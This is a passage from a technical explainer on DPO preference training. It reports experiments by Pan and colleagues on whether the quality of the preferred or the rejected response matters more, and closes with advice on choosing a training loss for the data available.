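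| Quality of the response that varies | Rejected response varies, preferred is the best (%) | Preferred response varies, rejected is the worst (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | – | 36.5 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Worst | 36.5 | – |

Changing the preferred response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. Widening the quality gap between the two had little effect in itself. When Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses the same and chose worse rejected ones, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

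They explain this by deriving the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws, that policy is proportional to

ref(y|x) · (frequency of y among preferred responses / frequency of y among rejected responses)^(1/β)

The formula treats the two frequencies symmetrically, so it doesn't by itself make preferred responses more important. Pan and colleagues add that two sets of rejected responses could differ only in responses that are rare among the preferred ones. The policy would then give those responses little probability whichever set it was trained on, so the choice of set would hardly matter.

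They also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if it never appears in the data. Work on likelihood displacement showed that this can't hold exactly in a real network, but no term in the loss specifically raises the probability of the missing response. A failure-only loss has this limitation for every good response.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as the preferred ones and sampled the rejected ones from the model during training. The win rate was 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for imitating the preferred responses alone. The small difference makes sense because pushes of nearly equal weight against a policy's own samples cancel on average. But these samples weren't labelled failures, and many were probably good answers, so the result doesn't conflict with the success of training on fresh samples that a checker has marked wrong.

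Where the rejected responses came from mattered more than how bad they were. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses the model generated raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when the preferred responses were poor.

The findings of Pan and colleagues and Duan and colleagues are compatible. AlpacaEval mainly rewards helpful answers, while the harmfulness score rewards avoiding bad ones, and failures are more directly informative about what to avoid. In both studies, DPO also improved substantially when the preferred responses were better.

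### Choosing a loss for the available data

These results suggest a different approach for each kind of data:

- **Good and bad responses to the same prompts:** Train on pairs and spend any remaining budget on better preferred responses. Add an imitation term, since DPO can lower its loss by suppressing the rejected response alone. Its weight needs tuning. Cho and colleagues calculate that at a common setting (β = 0.1 and an imitation weight of 1), imitation pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does.
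- **Pairs with unreliable preferred responses:** Keep the failures and replace the preferred responses with instructed samples from the model, as Duan and colleagues did. If no better positives are available, a failure-only loss may do about as well as DPO.
- **Separate successes and failures:** Start by imitating the successes. If outcomes are noisy, add contrast based on log-ratios with a large margin. If a checker gives the same verdict every time, failures may still help in practice, especially fresh ones.
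- **Only failures, from a model that usually succeeds:** Use a forward KL penalty with λ at or above 1/m, where m is the failure rate, and collect fresh failures if possible.
- **Only failures, from a model that almost always fails:** Look for successes before training, for example by sampling more attempts, using a stronger model or asking a person. Even a few show the model what to do, which thousands of failures may not.
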